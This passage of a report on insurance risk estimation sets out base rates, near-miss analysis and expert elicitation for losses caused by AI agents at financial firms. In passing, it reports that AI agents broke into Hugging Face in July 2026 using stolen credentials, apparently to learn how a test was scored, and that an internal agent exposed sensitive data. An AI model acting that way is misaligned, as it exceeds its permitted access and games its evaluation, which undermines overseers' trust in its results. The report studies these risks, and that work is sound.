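They also assume constant exposure, which is a much worse assumption for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an index of the use of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) that grew about nineteenfold between 2023 and 2025, or 4.4-fold a year. If use keeps growing at that pace, the third year will have about 3.6 times as much use as the first two combined. If shutdowns rise in proportion to use, two years without a shutdown are then consistent with as many as 11 in the third.

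### Reference classes

A record with no incidents leaves the range of plausible probabilities so wide that most of the information has to come from other kinds of event. A reference class is a set of past cases that an analyst treats as comparable, and the frequency within it is the base rate. But every case belongs to many classes. A large bank is also a firm in a particular country, a customer of a particular cloud provider and perhaps a company that was hacked last year. Each of those classes has a different base rate, and no fact about the bank makes one of them the correct choice.

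Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid it. A theory that requires beliefs to fit the evidence still has to specify which frequencies people should use, and an insurer gets no help from a theory that permits any belief.

A narrower class has more similar cases but fewer of them, so narrowing the class does not solve the problem either. The narrowest class for the invented firms, large losses to AI agents at financial firms, has no reliable count. An analyst can still calculate an answer from each of several classes and see how much the choice matters. Four classes seem worth considering for AI attackers.

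Intrusions run by people are the closest match for directed attacks. The targets, the defences and the cost of a breach are largely the same, and insurers have years of claims. The analyst then has to estimate what share of such intrusions agents will carry out. Businesses have also been reporting more cyber incidents as AI speeds up attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), so a base rate averaged over the past ten years would probably be too low for 2027.

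Computer worms resemble agents in that they spread without a person guiding each step. They can also hit many firms at once, so they are useful for thinking about an insurer's worst year, but they are less useful for thinking about theft from a bank. Halstead and Righetti report that WannaCry, the worm that North Korea apparently released in 2017 to raise money, brought in about $250,000, whereas an earlier targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million. A criminal with a capable agent would have good reason to copy the targeted attack.

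For undirected incidents, misuse by insiders may be the better comparison. Like an employee, a firm's own agent often has valid passwords and a legitimate reason to be on the network. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI harms, lists a March 2026 case in which an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. But employees fear dismissal and prison, and they rarely all go wrong on the same day, as a thousand copies of one model might. The units don't match either, since insider cases are counted per employee per year and nobody knows how many agent-hours equal one employee.

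Earlier attack tools that spread among criminals provide evidence about how quickly attackers adopt them. Exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked in 2017 turned up in both WannaCry and NotPetya within two months. Defenders were slower. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a security update. They think updates now arrive faster, and point to a 2021 flaw in Microsoft's email servers that owners had fixed on 80 percent of machines within ten days. These cases can help an analyst judge how quickly agents might take over attacks once good agents are freely available, but not what share of attacks they will eventually carry out.

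### The worm record

Worms are a useful worked example because their record is short and public, and estimating their frequency involves choices that an analyst of AI agents will also face. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, WannaCry and NotPetya, and estimate a probability of about 13 percent a year, which is two events divided by roughly 16 years. The Jeffreys prior adds half an event, so the average rate becomes 2.5 / 16, or about 0.16 a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.04 to 0.35. That range excludes a worm every year but includes rates from one every 25 years to one every three.

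The longer record comes from a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which runs from 1998 to 2023 and contains 17 major worms, four of which damaged data. The table below applies the Jeffreys prior to different ways of counting, and assumes that 2024 and 2025 added none.

| What counts, and from when | Events | Average rate per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-damaging worms since 2009 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.35 |
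| The same, with the 2017 pair as one outbreak | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01–0.24 |
| Data-damaging worms since 1998 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.06–0.31 |
| All major worms since 1998 | 17 | 0.65 | 0.42–0.92 |

The start date has little effect on the rate if only data-damaging worms count, because moving it from 2009 back to 1998 adds two worms but also eleven years. If all major worms count, the same move raises the average rate from 0.16 to 0.65, since the only major worms since 2009 are the same two that damaged data. Even moving the start back to 2007 adds the Storm and Conficker worms, which raises the count from two to four.

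The second row matters because WannaCry and NotPetya both used the leaked exploits, so they are not independent events. Treating them as a single outbreak cuts the rate by 40 percent. If one flaw in a popular AI model led to losses at 30 banks, an insurer would likewise have to choose whether to count one event or 30.

The list of events is also uncertain. Johansmeyer included a worm if some public source claimed more than $800 million in damage, and many of those claims don't explain how the damage was estimated. The dataset attributes $65 billion to SoBig and $67 billion to MyDoom, which Halstead and Righetti consider large overestimates. They trust the trend more than the amounts because they found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time. Independent evidence also shows that many early worms infected hundreds of thousands of computers or more.

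The trend is very unlikely to be chance. Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared between 1999 and 2004. If the rate had been constant at 17 in 27 years, the 16 years from 2009 should have brought about ten, and the probability of two or fewer is 0.3 percent. (That is a little too strong as a test, since the start of the quiet period is visible only in hindsight.)

Halstead and Righetti attribute the fall after 2005 to better security. Most early worms travelled by email. In 2003 Microsoft began issuing regular security updates, explicitly in response to worms, and introduced a filter that caught more than 90 percent of unwanted mail by the following year. A 2004 change to the default settings in Windows XP raised the share of users with current updates from 5 to 90 percent. Worms became harder to write as a result. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took one person an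 estimated two weeks to write. WannaCry and NotPetya probably each took at least a year of work at the skill level of state hackers.

The reason worms became rare matters more for AI than any row of the table. If amateurs lost interest, the record since 2009 is the right guide to the future. If they lost only the ability, and AI gives it back, the rate from 1999 to 2004, more than two major worms a year, becomes relevant again. Halstead and Righetti favour the second explanation, and the evidence on email filters and updates supports it. But today's software is much better defended than Windows was in 2001, and defenders will have AI too, so the early rate looks more like a high scenario than a forecast.

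### Near misses

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, since accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare to count. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, set up a programme to learn from events that could have led to one. It calls them accident precursors. The arithmetic is simple:

expected losses per year = near misses per year × probability that a near miss goes on to the full loss

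Nuclear plant operators have to report safety problems, and NRC staff search these reports for possible accident precursors. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), staff screened out 141 of the 165 reports issued that year and analysed the other 24. For each remaining event, they map the failures that happened onto accident sequences in a risk model of the plant, which gives the probability that the other safeguards would have failed as well. If an event knocks out one of three independent safeguards, and each of the other two fails once in 100 times, the probability is one in 10,000. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, staff calculate the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was out of order. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

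The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that 262 of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 passed the threshold. The last column below is the number of events in each band multiplied by the band's lowest probability, which is the least those events could have contributed.

| Probability of core damage, given the event | Events | Minimum expected accidents |
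|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | under 0.001 |

On these minimum figures, three events account for 0.30 of the 0.36 expected accidents, and the 96 mildest add almost nothing. So a record of near misses can omit hundreds of small events with little effect on the estimate, but omitting a single severe one could make the estimate much too low. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the main aim was always to estimate the combined risk from all plants, not the risk from any one of them. An insurer of 1,000 firms likewise wants an estimate of their combined risk.

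We can apply the method to AI agents by defining a near miss as a case where an agent gains unauthorized access to one of the 1,000 firms but causes no large loss. All the figures here are invented. The firms report 20 near misses a year. To cause a loss of more than $10 million, an agent would also have had to reach a valuable system before anyone noticed (one chance in five), get the authority to move money or destroy data there (one in five), and do damage that the firm could not quickly reverse (one in two). Multiplying these chances gives 2 percent, so the estimate is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 losses a year.

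The second number is much less certain than its nuclear counterpart, because the NRC has detailed models of each plant and there is no agreed model of how an intrusion by an agent develops. The three steps are also not independent, since an agent that is good enough to pass the first is more likely to pass the second. What an agent does next also depends on its goal, which is not a factor when modeling the failure of a pump. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had obtained credentials, which bring an attacker much closer to a large theft, but they seem to have wanted information about how a test was scored. An analyst might give that event a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a major loss, depending mostly on how likely it seems that the next agents will want something else.

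Selective reporting distorts both numbers. Suppose firms report only a quarter of their near misses, and the true number is 80. If the unreported ones were just as dangerous, the estimate should be 1.6 losses a year instead of 0.4. But firms are more likely to hide or overlook trivial cases. If the 60 missing cases each had only a 0.2 percent chance of becoming a large loss, they would add 0.12, for a total of 0.52. The estimate could therefore need to be multiplied by 4 or by only 1.3, and the reported cases alone aren't enough to determine which.

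The error can also go the other way. An analyst might try to estimate the 2 percent from past intrusions by people, by checking how many ended in a large loss. Suppose eight of 400 intrusions did, so the true share is 2 percent. The firms had to disclose all eight but reported only 92 of the other 392, so the public record contains eight large losses in 100 intrusions, or 8 percent. Multiplying 8 percent by the 100 reported intrusions still gives the correct eight losses, because the share is too high and the count too low by the same factor. But if the analyst takes the 8 percent from public reports and the count from monitoring software that detects all 400 intrusions, the estimate is 32 losses instead of eight.

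### What AI incident databases count

The NRC's method works because operators must report, and AI has no comparable reporting system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, to the financial filings of the companies that had built or used the systems. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the incident, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent. Journalists, victims or researchers made public almost all the other incidents in these databases. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

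Public attention favours some harms over others. A RAND study of 713 generative AI incidents and 249 lawsuits found that the incidents mostly involved misinformation and deepfakes. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that only use AI, the typical clients of an insurance broker, barely appear in the data so far. They may suffer few losses, or a bank whose AI system fails may tell only its lawyers and its insurer. An analyst who treated the absence of banks from the database as a count of zero and applied the rule of three would get a reassuring but nearly meaningless bound.

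Lawsuits do not supply what incident databases lack, because they record different things. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions with the AI Incident Database. Intellectual property accounts for 29 percent of the opinions, while the nearest category in the database accounts for 0.2 percent of incidents. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26 percent of the incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions. Combining the two records would therefore give a longer list but not one much closer to a count of intrusions.

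Near misses before a model's release are even harder to find. Only 2 percent of the incidents in the database happened before deployment, according to an overview by MIT researchers that uses a language model to classify the entries. The July 2026 intrusion began in a test. Other such events would probably remain known only within the companies, where METR found dozens more when it looked. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's system for aviation, which lets pilots report their own mistakes. That would help count near misses, but it would still leave out every case that nobody noticed.

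Changes in the number of entries over time are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries (1153 to 1253) between August and October 2025, and 148 (1471 to 1618) between May and July 2026. But Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, points out that some of the entries concern older events that surfaced late or waited for an editor, so the rate of new entries depends partly on how fast the editors work. The total also combines different types of harm. According to TechRound (2026), 179 of the 346 incidents logged for 2025 involved deepfakes, so more deepfakes could raise the total sharply even if intrusions stayed flat.

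Trout and colleagues made the most serious attempt to measure AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on banned accounts and harmful content. Their usage index combines the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with business spending on access to models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. They still found a decline when they removed any one of the nine data sources, and in 35 of the 36 versions with two removed.

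That is decent evidence that reported incidents have grown more slowly than use, but weaker evidence that AI has become safer per use. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. If the share of incidents that get recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, that alone would explain the whole decline. The incident index also doesn't distinguish harms from near misses, and most of it concerns consumers chatting with a model. None of this gives a rate for intrusions at banks. Even if the risk per use has fallen by 80 percent, a 19-fold rise in use would still leave almost four times as many incidents, and an insurer's payouts depend on the number of incidents rather than the risk per use.

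### A starting range for the invented firms

Since neither worms nor incident databases give a usable frequency for large losses at financial firms, the starting range for the running example comes from intrusions carried out by people. Suppose insurers' claims show 40 such intrusions a year among the 1,000 firms, each causing a loss of more than $10 million. The analyst then guesses what share of that number AI agents will account for in 2027. The guess runs from 1 percent, if agents remain the tool of a few skilled groups, to 25 percent, if many criminals hand most of the work to them. The middle value is 5 percent, the geometric mean of the two.

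| Agent share (invented) | Losses per year among 1,000 firms | Expected annual loss per firm, at $25 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | $10,000 |
| 5% | 2 | $50,000 |
| 25% | 10 | $250,000 |

The earlier figure of four losses a year, which came from guesses about attempts and success rates, lies inside this range. The range is too wide to rule out most answers a sensible expert might give, since its top is 25 times its bottom. It does rule out some, such as 100 losses. An expert who expects that many would have to explain how agents could cause more than twice as many losses as all human hackers do now.

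The loss model needs the average rather than the middle value, because the few very high rates add more to expected losses than the low rates subtract. If the analyst is 90 percent confident that the range contains the true rate, and the distribution is lognormal (so a rate below half the middle value is as likely as one above twice the middle value), the average is about 3.2 losses a year.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the agent share, since the figure of 40 losses a year is based on claims. Multiplying the two also assumes that agents take over attacks that people would otherwise have carried out. If people keep causing 40 losses a year and agents add to them, a 25 percent agent share means 13.3 losses out of a new total of 53.3. The estimate also omits undirected incidents, because human hackers do not break in by accident while doing another job. Adding half a loss a year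 for these incidents would barely change a range this wide, but a single faulty model used at many of the firms could change it a great deal.

A period with no reported losses may give the analyst little reason to lower the top of the range before merging it with a panel's answer. Suppose that the firms reported no such loss in the second half of 2026. At ten losses a year, the top of the range, the probability of a half-year with no reports is only 0.7 percent, compared with 37 percent at two a year. But the 0.7 percent rises to 8 percent if investigators recognise only half of the cases, and to 54 percent if agents also caused losses in 2026 at only a quarter of the rate they will reach in 2027.

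## Choosing a panel and running the elicitation

The starting range for the invented firms, 0.4 to 10 losses a year, is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of intrusions AI agents will carry out in 2027. An expert panel can narrow the range only if its members know different parts of the answer. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, know which steps of an attack still need a skilled person. Security staff at banks know how often they stop an intruder, and at what stage. People who evaluate AI models know what agents can already do. Insurance claims specialists know how an intrusion turns into a loss of more than $10 million, and how rarely that happens. Experienced forecasters have practice turning mixed evidence into probabilities, though they may know little about any of these subjects.

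In the running example, the organisers recruit twelve people: three penetration testers, three bank defenders, two model evaluators, two claims specialists and two superforecasters.

### Choosing the people

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe a procedure that grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government. They advise against relying on eminence to choose experts. They write that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations help organisers find candidates but are very poor guides to who will estimate well. Past accuracy on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have it at the start. Their main test is therefore whether a person can understand the questions. Beyond that, they look for variety in background, training and speciality.

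They recommend 10 to 20 people, although they cite evidence that accuracy improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12. The reason is that averaging cancels only the errors that experts don't share. If all the experts are equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, then for a panel of n people

typical error of the average = typical error of one expert × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

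If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3 (an invented figure), a panel of five has 66 percent of one expert's error, a panel of ten has 61 percent and a panel of twenty has 58 percent. Adding more experts cannot reduce the error below 55 percent. With a correlation of 0.1, five experts would reach 53 percent. A fourth penetration tester who reads the same threat reports as the other three therefore adds less than the first person from a field the panel lacks.

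Many of the best-informed people also have a stake in the answer. An AI company's employee may prefer a low number, and a seller of security software a high one. Excluding them all would leave few people who know what unreleased models can do. In SSHAC, the US procedure for estimating earthquake hazard at nuclear sites, proponent experts argue for a particular theory and resource experts explain particular data, while a separate team weighs the evidence (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, 2018). An AI company's employee could likewise present evidence to the panel and take questions without their estimate counting towards the result. For milder conflicts, the organisers can publish each member's employer and show the result with and without that member's answers.

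### Briefing and training

Hemming and colleagues warn that experts anchor on the figures they are shown, even irrelevant ones, and recommend handing out background data only after the first round of estimates. In its study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, SaferAI instead gave its experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases at the start, because they were estimating how far AI would move a known value and needed that value to answer. For the invented question, experts estimate a total, so the organisers can send the definitions and settling rules first and keep the range of 0.4 to 10 for the discussion.

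SaferAI also tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers in material he was reviewing. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, but only mildly to two. One of those two was the chance that the attackers manage to run their code on the victim's machines, which the team had raised from 50 to 85 percent. He called this "probably a little high" and suggested perhaps 60. He might have given that estimate anyway, or the false figure might have raised it. A test with one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, can't show which.

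Training mostly covers the form of the answers. Hemming and colleagues hold an opening meeting to go through the questions, and suggest practising on questions that resolve quickly, such as ones about the weather or share prices. Between that meeting and the discussion, members may consult anyone except each other. They should face no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. The invented panel has six questions: how many losses investigators will confirm, how many will occur, and, for directed and undirected attacks separately, the number of attempts per firm and the success rate. That leaves room for calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

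### The four-part question

IDEA, the procedure that Hemming and colleagues describe, stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It asks for each quantity in four parts. For the number of firms that lose more than $10 million, they are:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
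4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first because a person who has already written "four" tends to look for reasons why the answer is about four. Someone who starts with the lowest number has to imagine a year in which agents are still a novelty, and then, for the highest, a year in which every criminal group uses them. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless limits such as 0 and 1,000. The confidence scale goes no lower than 50 percent because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely mean.

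The evidence for this order is weak. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which members of the public gave their best guess either before or after the other three parts. Only one of nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy from leaving the best guess until last, and the order did not affect how well calibrated the ranges were. Average error was lower with the best guess last in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so there may be a small benefit, although the comparisons are not independent because each participant answered three types of question. Asking for the extremes first takes no extra work, but it does not protect against a badly informed panel.

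The fourth part, which asks experts to state their own confidence level, has somewhat better support. Many older methods fix the level and ask for, say, an 80 percent range. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested whether experts do better when they choose the level themselves. Across three studies of health experts and ecologists, 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68 percent of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. Two of the studies favoured the four-part version over the fixed level, though the benefit could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

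Since experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers have to rescale the ranges before comparing them. With lowest L, best guess B, highest U, stated confidence C and target level S:

new lowest = B − (B − L) × S / C

new highest = B + (U − B) × S / C

Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 1, a high estimate of 10 and a best guess of 3, and is 60 percent confident that the range contains the true value. Widening the range to 80 percent confidence gives 0.3 to 12.3. This adjustment is crude and can push the lower end below zero, in which case analysts cut it off at zero. Experts should see the new range and correct it if it doesn't match what they believe.

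"Best guess" is also ambiguous, because IDEA does not specify whether it means the most likely value, the middle value or the average. These can differ widely for a lopsided quantity. The lognormal distribution behind the starting range has a most likely value of about 0.8 losses a year, a middle value of 2 and an average of 3.2, so three experts who agreed completely could give answers that differ by a factor of four. The organisers should specify the average, because the loss model requires it.

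### Two rounds and a discussion

Members give their first estimates in private, with written reasons, so that a confident speaker can't sway the others. The organisers then check the answers for slips and send everyone a chart of the estimates, labelled with code names. In the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what would have to happen for the number to be that high or that low. Afterwards, each member gives a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.

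Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but using the median would have given most of the same benefit, because the first-round median was already no higher than 0.5.

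In a larger test with similar results, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) found that the group's combined answer almost always beat the individuals' answers, and that discussion removed ambiguities and improved the judgements further. But the questions were about the natural environment, where nobody adapts to defeat the forecast.

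### What four protocols do about disagreement

Suppose that, after the discussion, six members of the invented panel expect one loss and six expect seven. The average is four, which none of them expects. The main protocols differ in how they handle such a split.

| Protocol | How the experts interact | What happens to a lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Several anonymous rounds, with a summary of the answers after each | Repeated feedback draws the answers together; the organisers report the spread that remains |
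| IDEA | Private estimate, one discussion, second private estimate | Experts keep their own answers, and the organisers combine them by formula |
| SHELF | Private judgements, then a group discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution that reflects the whole debate |
| SSHAC | Workshops at which experts present data and rival theories | A team builds a model that covers every technically defensible view |

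Delphi is the oldest of the elicitation methods. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits it with the core principles of repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity protects junior members from senior ones, but people may still move towards the middle just because it is the middle. Some disagreements also remain after the last round. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, they differed over who should be responsible for which risks, largely because they weighed direct and indirect causes differently, which more data would not settle. They disagreed most about severity at the extremes, and an insurer's panel would probably disagree most about its worst year. For disagreements that Delphi can't resolve, the study suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to resolve their dispute.

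SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a way to reach agreement without asking anybody to change their mind. The facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. With the invented panel, that observer might give equal weight to rates of one and seven. This preserves the panel's disagreement, but a forceful member can still sway the group, and the final answer no longer shows who believed what.

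In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results, and the experts within each study also disagreed. Regulators and industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. In the process named after the committee, a team evaluates all the relevant data, models and methods rather than taking a vote, then builds a distribution meant to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Independent reviewers follow the work from the start and must approve it in a letter. Studies have four levels, with more people and more interaction at the higher ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats the degree of assurance that a regulator needs as one of the main criteria for choosing a level.

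For the invented panel, a SSHAC team would ask why one half expects seven losses. If the reason is a theory about how fast criminals adopt new tools, the team would test it against past cases and weight it by the evidence, regardless of how many panellists hold it. This seems to be the best way to handle a real scientific dispute, but also the most expensive. It also suits earthquakes better than AI, because a fault line changes little during a study. An insurer that needs a premium for 2027 would do better with IDEA, which takes two to six weeks once the questions are ready. A regulator setting capital rules for a whole industry could justify something closer to SSHAC. Under any protocol, the organisers should avoid reporting the split as "about four", because that would hide how much more likely the split makes both very quiet and very bad years.

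### SaferAI's ransomware panel

The most detailed public example of a panel on AI-enabled attacks is in SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025). SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. At that rate, filling the hypothetical panel of twelve would take about 57 invitations. The people who accept may also differ from those who refuse, for example by being more worried about AI.

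The panel followed the IDEA protocol and worked on one model, in which mid-level criminal groups attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. Its ten factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the ransom, the cost of recovery, and the probabilities that the attackers succeed at each of six successive steps, from getting in to getting paid.

The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability. Each level was defined by a hacking task from one of two public tests, Cybench or BountyBench. The experts assumed this was the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the factor for criminals with full access to that model. With ten factors, each expert made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, for a total of 200 numbers. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.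 The whole process could take up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine risk models and simulated experts for the rest.

The experts' written reasons are perhaps the most useful product. When estimating the number of attackers, some experts argued that the hardest barrier isn't technical, because ransomware gangs choose whom they work with. One gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang by using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed sharply about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. An analyst can investigate both disputes, which would not be possible with only a list of numbers.

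Experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no such limit. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its success rate. This limit matters less for the invented firms, whose success rate of one in 500 attempts could rise a hundredfold and still be only 20 percent. Their panel might therefore disagree as much about the success rate as about the number of attempts.

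Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, reasoning that someone who disagrees with well-informed colleagues should be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the distance of the best guess from the group average and the width of the range. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts behaved as expected and others hardly did. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be both distant and confident. A high correlation can be misleading if the calculation mixed dollars with percentages, because the units alone would give the dollar answers both larger distances and wider ranges.

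Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one factor at all five capability levels.

These findings don't show whether the experts were accurate, because nobody knows the true answers. No data connect a score on a hacking test to the number of ransomware attacks, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth. If twelve experts all expected between three and five losses at the invented firms, and the true rate was 20, their answers would still look excellent on every check described here. The panel has never been scored, so Murray and colleagues are right to advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

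### Signs of trouble in the raw answers

A reviewer can often tell from a panel's raw answers that something went wrong, but not whether the panel is right. The examples below are invented and, unless otherwise noted, refer to the number of losses among the 1,000 firms.

| What the reviewer sees | Possible explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 8, highest 2, or a success rate of 0.2 where others wrote 20 percent as "20" | The expert mixed up the boxes or the units | Ask the expert before correcting anything |
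| Fewer attacks with AI than the briefing gives without it | The expert missed the baseline, or thinks defenders gain more | Show both numbers and keep the answer if the written reason supports it |
| The same number at every level of AI capability | Fatigue, or a belief that skill isn't what limits attackers | Ask which, and spread the questions over more days |
| A range of 3 to 4 with 95 percent confidence | Overconfidence | Ask what could bring the count to 10, then ask for the range again |
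| A range of 0 to 1,000 | The expert doesn't know, or fears being wrong | Ask for a story that leads to 1,000, or let the expert skip the question |
| One answer of 300 and eleven below 10 | A misreading, or rare knowledge | Discuss it before the second round and report the median beside the average |
| Six answers near 1 and six near 7 | Two readings of the question, or two theories | Clarify the wording, and report both groups if they remain |
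| Second answers that all sit at the first-round average, with no new reasons | Conformity | Ask each expert privately what changed their mind, and report both rounds |

Deleting a strange answer is almost never right. Hemming and colleagues would remove an outlier only if it is clearly and uncontroversially wrong, such as a probability above 1. An organiser who removes answers for being extreme will get a narrow range and be unable to tell whether the experts really agreed.

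Conformity is the hardest failure to notice because a reviewer who sees only the final answers might mistake their close agreement for success. The organisers should therefore give the reviewer the answers from both rounds and all the written reasons. If the answers converged because, for example, somebody pointed out that the question includes attacks through suppliers, the written reasons will include that point.

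Dropouts can produce a similar illusion. Suppose ten members answer 3 in the first round and two answer 15, for an average of 5. If those two leave before the second round and nobody else changes their answer, the average falls to 3. The reviewer should therefore compare the second-round answers with the first-round answers of the same ten people, and ask the other two why they left.

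## Weighting experts by their measured performance

A simple average gives all twelve members of the invented panel equal influence, however well or badly they judge their own uncertainty. Suppose expert A estimates that between 0.5 and 40 of the 1,000 firms will suffer a large loss in 2027, with a middle value of 5. Expert B's range is 15 to 25, with a middle value of 20. B seems to know more but may only be more confident. The investigators won't settle the count until 2029, but the organisers can get some evidence much sooner by scoring both experts on calibration questions.

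In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way of turning the results into weights. He called it the classical model because it is closely linked to classical statistics. The FAIR Institute's *Aggregating expert opinion in risk analysis* describes it as the most popular method for combining many experts' distributions. Scientists relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to study food-borne disease (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

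### How the accuracy score works

Experts answer about ten or more calibration questions, giving a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value for each. A 5% value of 15 means the expert sees a 5 percent chance that the true number is 15 or lower. The 50% value is the median, whereas the panel's earlier "best guess" was an average. Organisers who plan to use the classical model therefore have to change the "best guess" wording and calculate the average afterwards.

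The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count how often it fell into each bin and compare the observed shares, s, with p. For N questions:

mismatch = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. The mismatch is zero if the shares equal p. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, the mismatch varies by chance, roughly following a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The score for statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. In a spreadsheet, the formula is CHISQ.DIST.RT(mismatch, 3).

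Suppose experts A and B each answer ten calibration questions. A's counts are (1, 4, 4, 1), so the truth fell below A's 5% value once, in each of the two middle bins four times, and above A's 95% value once. B's counts are (3, 2, 2, 3).

A: 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, so the score is 0.83

B: 20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)) = 15.0, so the score is 0.002

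B's 90 percent ranges missed the true value on six of ten questions. A well-calibrated expert would miss six or more in only about one of every 7,000 sets of ten questions. Other results are harder to judge by eye.

| Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
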